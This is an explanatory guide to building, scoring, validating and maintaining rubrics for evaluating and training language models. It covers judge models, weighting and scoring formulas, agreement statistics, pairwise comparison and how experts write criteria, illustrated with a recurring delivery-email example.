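# Rubrics for evaluating and training language models: how to build them, maintain them and budget for them

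## What a rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may produce an answer to a question, a letter or a long research report. Developers use rubrics to score such work when a task has no single right answer that a computer could look up. They use the scores to compare models and, more recently, to train them.

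A model might be given the prompt "Write a brief email to a customer. The desk she expects on 3 May will arrive on 10 May." A rubric for this prompt might have four lines.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The email gives 10 May as the new delivery date. | +5 |
| The email offers help if the new date does not suit the customer. | +3 |
| The email apologises for the delay. | +2 |
| The email gives a reason for the delay that the prompt does not contain. | −4 |

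Each line is a criterion, a statement that an output can meet or fail (or, in some rubrics, meet to a degree). The number beside it is its weight, the points it adds to the score when an output meets it. A negative weight marks a fault, so an email that "meets" the last line has that fault and loses points.

A verdict is the decision on whether one output meets one criterion. People can give verdicts, but they are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use a second language model, called the judge. The judge receives the prompt, the output and the criterion, and returns "met" or "not met", often with a sentence of explanation. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, the judge assesses one criterion at a time. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, does the same, because when a judge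 sees all the criteria together, its verdict on one tends to influence its verdict on the next. The toolkit also allows a third verdict for when the judge cannot tell whether the criterion is met.

Weights need as much thought as wording. The experts behind PRBench first place each criterion on one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then pick a number within that level, such as 8 to 10 for something the answer fails without or 1 to 3 for a welcome extra. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats such numbers as claims about relative importance that one can test against expert opinion. For example, the weights in the email rubric imply that the date matters two and a half times as much as the apology, which a customer service manager might well dispute.

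### Where rubrics come from

The word "rubric" once meant a heading in a document or the instructions on an exam paper. Its present sense comes from schools and examination boards, which needed different markers to give the same essay the same grade. From the 1940s, some American examiners had two or more trained readers each give an essay one overall mark. The method spread fast between about 1975 and 1990, but critics complained that a mark of 3 out of 4 didn't show students what to fix. Scoring guides with separate criteria gave more detail. One from a 1969 study at the City University of New York had five criteria, from ideas to spelling, and three levels of accomplishment. But these guides introduced the halo effect, in which a reader's mark on one criterion influences their marks on the others. Using a judge that scores one criterion at a time is a remedy for the same problem. *From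 Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to this tradition and argues that its core logic has stayed the same while the work being marked and the marker have changed.

### Grain and scope

Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, such as a score from 1 to 10 for an email. An analytic rubric grades each dimension of quality separately, so the same email might get 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for tone. An atomic rubric consists of yes/no statements, like the four lines above, and the judge decides only whether something is there, not how good it is. These categories can overlap. For example, Chen and colleagues classify PRBench as analytic, although its experts write criteria with true-or-false answers, and *Autorubric*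 allows yes/no lines, graded scales and unordered categories in one rubric.

Rubrics also differ in how many prompts they apply to. The email rubric is task-specific. It names 10 May, so it is useless for any other prompt. A shared rubric applies to many prompts, so it has to stay general. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of training with rubrics, used both kinds. Its shared rubric had lines such as "response is concise", while its task-specific rubrics had 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question.

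A constitution is more general still. It is a list of principles for all of a model's behaviour, for example that it should be helpful, harmless and honest. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes constitutions and rubrics as the same object at different levels of generality. It writes the constitution as P(R), a distribution over possible criteria before the prompt is known, and the rubric as a draw from P(R|x), the distribution once the prompt x is known. This notation organises the literature, and few systems actually compute the distributions, but it shows where general principles have to be turned into specific criteria. For example, "be honest" applies to the email about the desk, but someone still has to derive from it that the email must not invent a reason for the delay.

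The opposite extreme is the programmatic test, which is code that checks the output. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a test is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, checked by code instead of a judge. Code costs little to run and returns the same result every time. But a search for "10 May" would fail an email that says "May 10th", and no simple search can recognise an apology. A developer can use code for the criteria that allow it and a judge for the rest.

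### From verdicts to a score

The usual formula divides the points an output has earned by the most it could have earned:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a model's email gives the new date, apologises, and blames a storm that the prompt never mentioned. It earns 5 points for the date and 2 for the apology, loses 4 for the storm, and earns nothing for an offer of help because it didn't make one. The positive weights sum to 10, so the score is (5 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.30. Without the storm, the score would have been 0.70.

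Dividing by the sum of the positive weights puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. Negative weights are left out of the sum because, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains, avoiding a fault adds no points, so a flawless output scores exactly 1.

When a criterion can be met to different degrees, it gets a graded score instead of a yes or no. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives full points for a criterion met, half for one partly met, none for an omission and minus half for an error. One answer met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 1.5) ÷ 7, or 35.7 out of 100. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), the judge gives each criterion a whole-number score, which is multiplied by the criterion's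 weight. Two good qualities with weights 10 and 5 and scores 4 and 2 earn 50 of a possible 60 points. A fault with weight −10 and score 3 subtracts 30, so the final score is 20 ÷ 60, or 33.3 out of 100.

Faults can make a score negative. An email that invents a storm and does nothing else gets −4 ÷ 10 = −0.40. If a model scores 0.80, 0.30 and −0.40 on three prompts, its plain average is 0.23. If the evaluator first raises the negative score to zero, the average becomes 0.37. Evaluators use both rules, even for the same benchmark, so two published figures can differ for this reason alone. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure of HealthBench, a well-known set of health conversations with criteria by physicians, as averaging first and then clipping the average to the range from 0 to 1. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025)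 gives pseudocode that clips each response's score.

*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, does not clip scores at all, on the grounds that a wrong answer with added fabrications is actively misleading and so worse than an unhelpful one. That seems right wherever harmful answers are a concern, because clipping each response's score gives a harmful answer and a blank one the same zero. Clipping only the average, as PRBench also does, keeps most of the information and still avoids a negative overall score.

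The wording of a criterion also affects the score. If the last line of the email rubric is reworded as "The email gives no reason that the prompt does not contain" and given +4, the email with the storm scores (5 + 2) ÷ 14 = 0.50 instead of 0.30, though neither the email nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their pitfalls in this positive way. Akyürek and colleagues get the same result with what they call min-normalised scoring, which measures each score from the lowest possible total. Here that gives (3 + 4) ÷ (10 + 4) = 0.50. They use it to compare categories of criteria, because on some prompts every criterion in a category is negative, which leaves the usual formula with no positive points to divide by. The drawback of either method is that a blank email scores 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29, because it invents nothing. For a rubric made up only of faults, *Autorubric*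 starts the score at 1 and deducts from there.

A judge can also score an output without the formula. In one variant, Gunjal and colleagues show the judge the whole rubric and have it return a single rating from 1 to 10. This removes the need to tune the weights, but the developer loses the record of which criteria the output failed.

### Scores for measuring and scores for training

To evaluate a model, the developer runs it on a fixed set of prompts, scores each output and averages the scores. Each prompt normally counts equally, regardless of the length of its rubric. A PRBench rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, so a criterion of typical weight in the shortest rubric affects the final score about three times as much as one in the longest. The developer can also group the verdicts on individual criteria to see, for instance, that a model gets the law right but the procedure wrong.

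In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores of its own attempts. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness so the answers differ. Each answer is called a rollout. The judge scores every rollout against the rubric, and that score is the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text like the better rollouts becomes slightly more likely and text like the worse ones slightly less likely. If four emails score 0.80, 0.30, 0.30 and −0.40, their average is 0.25. The adjustment favours text like the email at 0.80 and disfavours text like the one at −0.40, while the two at 0.30 have little effect because they are close to the average. The process then repeats with the next prompt. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had GPT-4o mini judge them, and adjusted the model with GRPO,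 a common algorithm that compares rollouts within their group in this way. When all the rollouts earn the same score, the model has no differences to learn from, so developers worry about saturation, where nearly every output meets a criterion.

Training compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, so some choices about the formula matter less than they do in evaluation. Min-normalised scoring, for example, shifts and rescales all the scores for a prompt in the same way, so their order doesn't change. But raising negative scores to zero makes the email that only invents a storm tie with a blank one, so training doesn't discourage the invention.

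### Measuring agreement

All of these numbers are calculated from verdicts, which differ between raters. To find out how far to trust a judge, developers have the judge and one or more people rate the same outputs, then compare their verdicts.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of verdicts on which two raters coincide. It flatters a judge whenever one answer dominates. If 90% of outputs meet a criterion, a judge that returns "met" without reading anything will agree with a careful person 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

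kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term depends on how often each rater says "met". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through a series of cases, two of which fit a person and a judge who rate 100 outputs on one criterion:

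| | Both say met | Only the person says met | Only the judge says met | Both say not met | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half the outputs meet it | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Most outputs meet it | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |

In the lower row, the person says "met" 90 times and the judge 85 times. By chance, both would say "met" in 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of cases and "not met" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so they would agree in 0.78 of cases. They actually agree in 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. Kappa is low because they often disagree about failures, which are usually what the developer is looking for. At least one of them saw a failure in 20 outputs, but they agreed on only 5 of those.

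Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, by coming out low when raters agree closely. In a validation exercise in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items but got a kappa of 0.00. One of them had said yes every time, and the formula then gives zero however often the two agree. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside measures corrected for chance, including Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters. Anyone who publishes a kappa should also report the raw agreement and how often each rater said "met".

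*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. It found that a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. The correction explains only part of the drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.70. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them, which probably explains much of the rest. A middling kappa also doesn't always mean the judge is poor. On PRBench, the chosen judge's kappa with two experts averaged 0.60, close to the 0.59 between the experts themselves.

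Developers often care less about exact verdicts than about which output or model is better. Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on that order. Spearman's version replaces scores with ranks and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). A judge's general leniency doesn't affect it. On a set of 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found a judge that scored outputs 0.17 too high on average but still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores. In another of their tests, two judges using identical criteria put three research systems in the same order, but one gave OpenAI's system 0.62 and the other gave it 0.77. A rubric score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge, so a rubric version, the frozen state of a rubric that a developer can come back to, has to fix the judge model and its prompt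 along with the criteria and weights.

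## Choosing whether to use a rubric, and in what form

Before writing any criteria, a developer should identify the decision the score will be used for. If the firm that sends the email about the late desk is choosing between two models, it needs to know which one writes better emails, but it doesn't need an exact score for either. If it has promised customers that no email will invent a reason for a delay, it needs to know how often that happens. A ranking won't help, because the better of two models may still invent a reason in one email out of ten. If it wants to improve the model's instructions, it needs to know which faults are common. If it is training a model, it needs a score for every rollout.

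A rubric can serve all of these purposes, which is much of its appeal, but another method may be cheaper or more accurate for any single one.

### Tests and reference answers

If code can check whether an output is right, the developer should use code instead of a rubric. The choice is harder when a test covers only part of what matters.

One alternative to a rubric is a reference answer, an example of a good answer that the judge compares with the output. It saves the expert from explaining what makes an answer good. It works well only when good answers to a question all look alike. If the reference email offers the customer a refund of the delivery fee, a judge may mark down an email that offers a different delivery day, though the customer might prefer that. Rubrics derived from a single reference can have the same problem. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Rubrics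 Fail* that such criteria are either so specific that they penalise other valid answers or too generic to be useful.

Real outcomes can't always replace a rubric either. A legal brief can lose because the facts were bad or win because the law was clear, regardless of its quality.

### Pairwise comparison

In pairwise comparison, a person or a judge model sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving one thing an absolute value. To turn many such choices into a ranking, evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength θ and sets

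probability that A beats B = e^θA ÷ (e^θA + e^θB)

If A wins 67% of the time, its strength is about 0.7 above B's.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers grade the same 30 tasks both ways. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 that former commercial lawyers wrote for the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen were transactional, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase, and 14 were from litigation, such as answering the arguments in a brief. Each task had its own rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, some of them negative. Legal experts wrote the rubrics and other experts reviewed them.

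To compare rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, Yang and colleagues needed answers whose quality was known independently, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write them under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They collected 50 answers per task at each level. The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

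| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favour the higher level (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks on which pooled judgments put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The often-quoted correlations of 0.908 and 0.150 make a single comparison look better than it was. A lawyer who compared two answers picked the intended one about two times in three, and pooling many such judgments produced the higher correlation. If 17 lawyers vote independently and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. In the study, each pair of levels on each task had between 11 and 23 comparisons. The correlation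 is also coarse, because with three levels and no ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The correlations are more useful to a developer who plans to pool many judgments, and the first row is more useful to one who will judge each pair once.

Even so, on 30 tasks, the lawyers' pooled rubric scores were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses at telling any pair of levels apart. The scores for individual criteria show one cause. When Yang and colleagues compared "excellent" with "intermediate" answers on the same positive criterion, the two had equal points in 75.4% of cases, while the excellent answer had more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. Most comparisons therefore gave no information about which answer was better, and the rest nearly cancelled out. Total scores were widely spread, so the ties weren't caused by every answer getting full marks. In five rubrics that Yang and colleagues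 examined, 67 of the 84 criteria concerned one of the six dimensions, but mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether an answer mentions the relevant clauses would miss poor analysis of them.

Yang and colleagues suggest two broader reasons. Relative judgments may be easier, and legal quality may be partly tacit, so that lawyers recognise it but can't list its ingredients. The researchers accept that their data can't distinguish these explanations from a narrower one, that these particular rubrics were a poor fit for the differences the researchers had built in.

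There is also a serious problem with length. The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a grader who always picked the longer answer would have beaten every lawyer in the study. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that length helps the longer answer by an amount L, that everything else helps the excellent answer by Q, and that neither changes when the lengths swap. Then

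0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. On this model about two thirds of the original advantage went with length, and lawyers comparing answers of equal length would pick the excellent one 57.0% of the time. That isn't far above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the rubric scores may have benefited from length too. The lawyers did not score the lengthened answers with the rubrics. The model may also overstate bias, since a longer answer often contains more useful analysis, and the rewritten answers may really have been better than the ones they replaced.

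The study shows that rubrics written and reviewed by experts can fail to distinguish between outputs that differ, even when other experts apply them. It provides much weaker evidence that lawyers' preferences measure legal quality.

It is hard to say how far this finding applies beyond law. Eight judge models also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favoured the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons and 46.5% of rubric scorings. But the models judged the same answers to the same 30 tasks, with the same link between quality and length. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that comparison also beat absolute scoring for essays, but that a pairwise judge with access to the rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading on American law exams. Similar results seem likely for other long work with many aspects to judge, such as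 consulting reports, but less likely for the delivery email, because a charming email with the wrong date could easily win a comparison it should lose.

Pairwise comparison also has drawbacks. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, and some favour whichever answer comes first. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 judgments per prompt, whereas rubric scoring takes ten, and a group of 16 rollouts has 120 pairs. Evaluators can reduce the work by sampling pairs, but each new model still needs fresh comparisons. A ranking alone also doesn't show why an output lost, so a developer can't audit it criterion by criterion.

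A judge can also use a rubric to compare two outputs, as in *Open Rubric System* (2026). For some benchmarks, that paper's judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie, which removes much of the effect of position. Some form of comparison is probably the best starting point for a developer who only wants to know which model is better. A developer who also needs to know what went wrong, or whether a model is good enough to release, will still need criteria.

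### Counting errors

Sometimes it's easier to list what is wrong with an output than what a good one must contain. Ikezogwo and colleagues use this idea in Implicit Error Counting, a training reward. They recommend it when many outputs are acceptable, a good output is one without errors, and the errors are easy to locate. They tested it on virtual try-on, in which a model produces a picture of a customer wearing a garment. The fabric may fall in many acceptable ways, but a short sleeve that should be long is clearly an error.

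In the first, explicit version, the judge lists the errors under each of several headings, and a formula converts the weighted count into a score. These scores were too erratic to train on, because the judge could find no errors in one picture and seventeen in a nearly identical one. In the later, implicit version, the judge counts errors internally and returns only a score from 0 to 1 for each of five aspects, such as colour and pattern, along with a short summary. A serious error, such as the wrong type of garment, pushes that aspect's score towards zero. The reward is the average of the five scores, rescaled within each group of candidates so that hard and easy prompts produce rewards of similar size.

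After training with this reward, the model's pictures had a weighted error count of 5.31 on one half of the test set, compared with 5.60 after training with generated rubrics and 6.02 before either kind of training. On the other half, the counts were 5.20, 5.53 and 5.49 respectively, so training with rubrics made the pictures slightly worse. Training with a single overall score from the judge also did better than rubrics, with counts of 5.37 and 5.28, so much of the advantage over rubrics didn't require counting errors.

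Ikezogwo and colleagues measured success by counting errors, which may have favoured their method, though pictures from the error-counting model also did best on the other measures. They checked the error count against people's judgments on only 25 sets of pictures. Its top choice matched people's favourite 60% of the time, compared with 30% for rubric scores. They did not run a large human comparison of the trained models or test the method on text. Error counting looks worth trying for text such as translations, where faults are easy to point to, but the developer can't see exactly which errors produced a given score. A rubric of negative criteria does show this, but it catches only the faults that its writer thought of.

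### One rubric for each task or one for all

A developer who decides to use a rubric must then choose between task-specific rubrics and a shared one. Task-specific rubrics can reflect what quality means in each task. A rubric for factual accuracy, for example, could do harm if applied to a short story. With a shared rubric, the developer writes and tests it only once, and a score on each criterion means roughly the same thing across prompts.

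Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, support the case for task-specific rubrics with a theorem. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the scores that an output gets on n fixed criteria, and let R be its true reward, meaning how good it really is. The theorem states that for any such set of criteria there is some R, not constant, that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them. The best that a weighted sum can then do is to predict the average of R every time:

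lowest possible value of E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − αₙcₙ − β)²] = Var(R)

Here the α's are weights, β is a constant, and E means the average over all prompts and outputs.

To prove this, we can subtract each criterion's average from it and treat the result as a vector with one coordinate for every possible pair of prompt and output. Covariance then works like a dot product, so vectors with zero covariance are at right angles. The n criteria span at most n dimensions, and there are vastly more possible outputs than criteria, so some direction R is at right angles to all of them.

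For example, suppose a rubric checks only whether an email apologises and whether it gives the new date. A model writes four kinds of email equally often: with both, with only an apology, with only the date, and with neither. A customer is satisfied when an email has exactly one of the two. Half of the emails that apologise satisfy her, and so do half of those that don't, so apologising has no correlation with her satisfaction. The same is true of giving the date, so no weighted sum of the two checks correlates with her satisfaction either.

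But hardly anyone has preferences like that, so the theorem doesn't show that rubrics entirely miss what people actually value. It takes a rubric and constructs a reward that the rubric misses completely, whereas developers start with what they value and pick criteria to match. For a real preference to be uncorrelated with the email rubric, giving the right date would have to make no difference, on average, to how good an email is. Also, for any reward there is a set of criteria that captures it perfectly, even if the only criterion is "how good is this output?"

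The theorem also covers only weighted sums. If the scoring rule is "one but not both", the odd customer's satisfaction follows exactly from the two criteria. Nor does the theorem favour task-specific rubrics, because a rubric for one prompt is also a finite set of criteria, and the same proof applies to the possible answers to that prompt. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that adaptive criteria escape the problem, and they say that the theorems are not meant to refute fixed criteria in practice. Chen and colleagues claim more than the proof establishes when they cite the work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex rewards.

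The choice of scope therefore depends on how varied the prompts are. A firm that sends thousands of emails about late furniture can use one shared criterion that refers to the prompt, such as "the email gives the new delivery date stated in the prompt", instead of writing a separate criterion for each email. If the prompts range from tax questions to wedding speeches, the criteria that fit all of them will be too vague to separate good answers from bad ones.

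### Grades, numbers and weights

Shan and Shao describe yes/no criteria as easy to add up but coarse, written critiques as expressive but hard to turn into numbers, and graded levels as a compromise. Grades can record that one apology is gracious and another grudging, but *SoK* reports that finer scales lower agreement between graders. The high share of ties in the legal study is a reason to consider grades when most outputs meet the basic requirements. Another way to separate such outputs is to add a harder yes/no criterion, such as "the email acknowledges that the customer may have arranged to be at home". For most uses, yes/no criteria are a sensible default, with grades for the few qualities that come in degrees.

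There is no established best number of criteria. Yang and colleagues used however many the experts had written. Adding criteria covers more of the task but reduces the share of the score that each one carries. In a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria, an email with the wrong date loses only 5% of the points. Near-duplicates also distort the score. If one criterion requires the new date and another requires saying when the desk will arrive, the date counts twice, whatever the stated weights. It helps to check whether failing a proposed criterion would ever change the decision that the score is for.

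Experts usually set the weights by judgment. If the developer has preferences or overall ratings from experts, a regression can estimate weights that predict them. With enough data, a regression gives an irrelevant criterion a weight close to zero, while a weight set by hand keeps adding noise until someone notices. But a regression can also reproduce the experts' biases. Weights fitted to the lawyers' choices in *JudgmentBench*, for example, might well have rewarded length.

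Negative criteria need particular care, because long answers have more room for faults. When GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics, the average points for met criteria rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones. But deductions rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, and the excellent answers came last. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent answers beat intermediate ones from 37% to 83% when GPT-5.4 graded, but only from 57% to 63% when humans did. The deductions may have been correct, because the longer answers may have contained more errors. A developer who sees this pattern should read some of the deductions before changing any weights, and should report points earned and lost separately.

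### Criteria that depend on other criteria

The usual formula treats criteria as independent, but often they aren't. Suppose an email about the desk gives 12 May instead of 10 May, apologises, and offers help if 12 May doesn't suit. The judge correctly finds an offer, worth 3 points, and an apology, worth 2, so the email scores (3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.50. An email that gives the right date and nothing else also scores 0.50. Yet the offer in the first email is of little use to the customer, who will be planning around the wrong day.

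*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this false credit and proposes a method, GEAR, to reduce it. A language model first marks which criteria depend on which others. Some of these links are prerequisites, as in the example above. Others are activation conditions, as when a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. When a prerequisite or activation condition isn't met, GEAR keeps only a fraction λ of the dependent criterion's points, by default 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition.

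| Treatment of the offer of help | Points for the offer | Score of the email with the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 3 | 0.50 |
| Weak prerequisite (λ = 0.6) | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Strong prerequisite (λ = 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| All or nothing (λ = 0) | 0 | 0.20 |

The judge may also be unsure whether the condition holds. If p is its score for the dependent criterion and q its score for the condition, both between 0 and 1, GEAR uses

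adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

With p = 1, q = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the offer keeps 76% of its points. If a criterion has several conditions, GEAR multiplies their factors.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each scoring rule and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with the plain sum, 72.6 with GEAR and 64.0 with the all-or-nothing rule. The all-or-nothing rule probably did worse than the plain sum because a single mistake by the judge about a condition removes the credit for everything that depends on it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. In a blind test on 250 pairs of answers, people chose the GEAR-trained model's answer 72.9% of the time when they had a preference, though they were judging fit to the rubric, not expert accuracy.

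The links seem fairly sound. Two people checked 180 of them and found 91.7% valid, though nobody measured how many links the model had missed. When the links were placed at random, the score on the medical tasks fell slightly below the plain sum's. GEAR can't express alternatives, such as a rubric that accepts either a refund or a replacement.

A simpler option than a new formula is to write the condition into the criterion, as in "The email gives 10 May as the new date and offers help if that date does not suit." Lv and colleagues also tested this. Across both models, it raised the average from 66.5 to 70.2, which is more than half of the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3.

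## Writing rubrics with experts

In *JudgmentBench*, legal rubrics written by experts failed to separate good answers from weaker ones, so hiring experts isn't enough. A lawyer may draft excellent notes about leases and still struggle to say what makes one note better than another. It helps to have the expert judge real outputs and write the criteria from those judgments. The developer first words the task, recruits writers and collects outputs of varied quality. An expert then says which outputs are better and why, and the developer turns those reasons into criteria and sets their weights. The rubric then goes to a second expert, and the developer settles any disagreements before freezing it.

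### Tasks, writers and sample outputs

Many faults in a rubric come from the prompt. Given a prompt for "a note about our lease", one lawyer will expect two paragraphs for a finance director and another will expect a full legal opinion. The problem often appears only later, when two experts agree about what an output contains but disagree about whether it belongs there. The remedy is a prompt that specifies the reader, the purpose, the length and the facts that decide the answer. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, encouraged experts to hint at the relevant country or state in their questions, partly because this made the criteria less subjective.

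It also helps to write down the correct answer and the likely mistakes before drafting any criteria, as *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional problems, does for every task. If a response that makes those mistakes would still pass the mandatory criteria, the rubric is too easy. An expert who can't name any likely mistakes may need a different task.

When recruiting experts, developers should test them on the work as well as check their credentials. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video editing and other post-production work, screened about 50 candidates with a portfolio review, a short video interview and a calibration exercise, and accepted 20. The experts whose background best matched the tasks wrote the rubrics, and others reviewed and graded. In calibration, several people score the same work and discuss their differences. Northeastern University's *Designing Effective Rubrics*,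 a guide for teachers, recommends doing this until graders agree 80% of the time. Graders can easily reach that target when nearly every output meets the criteria, so the samples should include some clear failures.

Experts in a field may not know how to write a rubric. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) point out in *iRULER* that people new to rubrics tend to write ambiguous criteria, which lowers agreement between graders. Their tool scores a draft against a "rubric of rubrics" and suggests changes. In an experiment with 36 people, it led to better rubrics than simpler tools did, although a language model did the scoring. Writers who need this kind of help often produce criteria that anyone could have written, such as "the note is well organised".

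The developer then runs the prompt through several models, strong and weak, to get outputs that really differ. If all the outputs come from one good model, the expert will write criteria about trivia. One clinician who worked on *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) complained that scoring some notes meant finding "a distinction without a difference".

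Next, the expert compares outputs and explains each choice. The first explanation is often something like "this one is more professional", so someone has to keep asking which words in the output gave that impression. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes an interactive scoring tool, suggests grouping outputs by score and looking for what the outputs in each group share and how they differ from the next group. Comparison can't reveal something that every output lacks, so the expert should also say what they would have added. The *AgenticVBench* experts began with the criteria they would use in a normal production review, then worked with the project team to turn them into separate checks.

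### Why first drafts change

Some developers don't show model outputs to the people who write the criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), annotators write 2 to 10 yes/no items from the instruction alone, so that no response can influence them. For example, they can infer from a request for a walking tour for elderly people that the route needs rest breaks.

The best-known evidence against this approach comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "criteria drift". The paper describes a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading outputs.

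Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria, has the user grade outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those grades. They gave it to nine people who build products with language models. Each participant had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, began by failing any output in which an entity was not a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the entities were. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags, but in some outputs "#Nike" had become "Nike". One participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it included without the symbol. A third said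 they had marked some outputs as bad only to stay consistent with their earlier grades. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs, which is a strong claim to base on nine volunteers and one simple task. They doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the participants were adapting them to what the model did, but the sessions were too short to test this. Their conclusion is still plausible, and they cite earlier research in which teachers changed their rubrics as they marked more assignments.

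Later research also found that criteria change. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and lay users added criteria while reviewing outputs but paid less attention to some of their earlier themes. The paper raises the question of how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs. The difference matters because if every sample is accurate but long-winded, an expert may add a criterion about length and forget the one about accuracy, which the next model might fail.

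The best compromise is probably for the expert to list what matters before seeing any outputs, then revise the list after reading some. For each new criterion, the expert should ask whether an answer could be good without meeting it. For example, if the best sample contains a table, the expert may add "includes a table" even though a good answer doesn't need one. The developer should also hold back some outputs while the expert writes the criteria, then check that the criteria work on those too.

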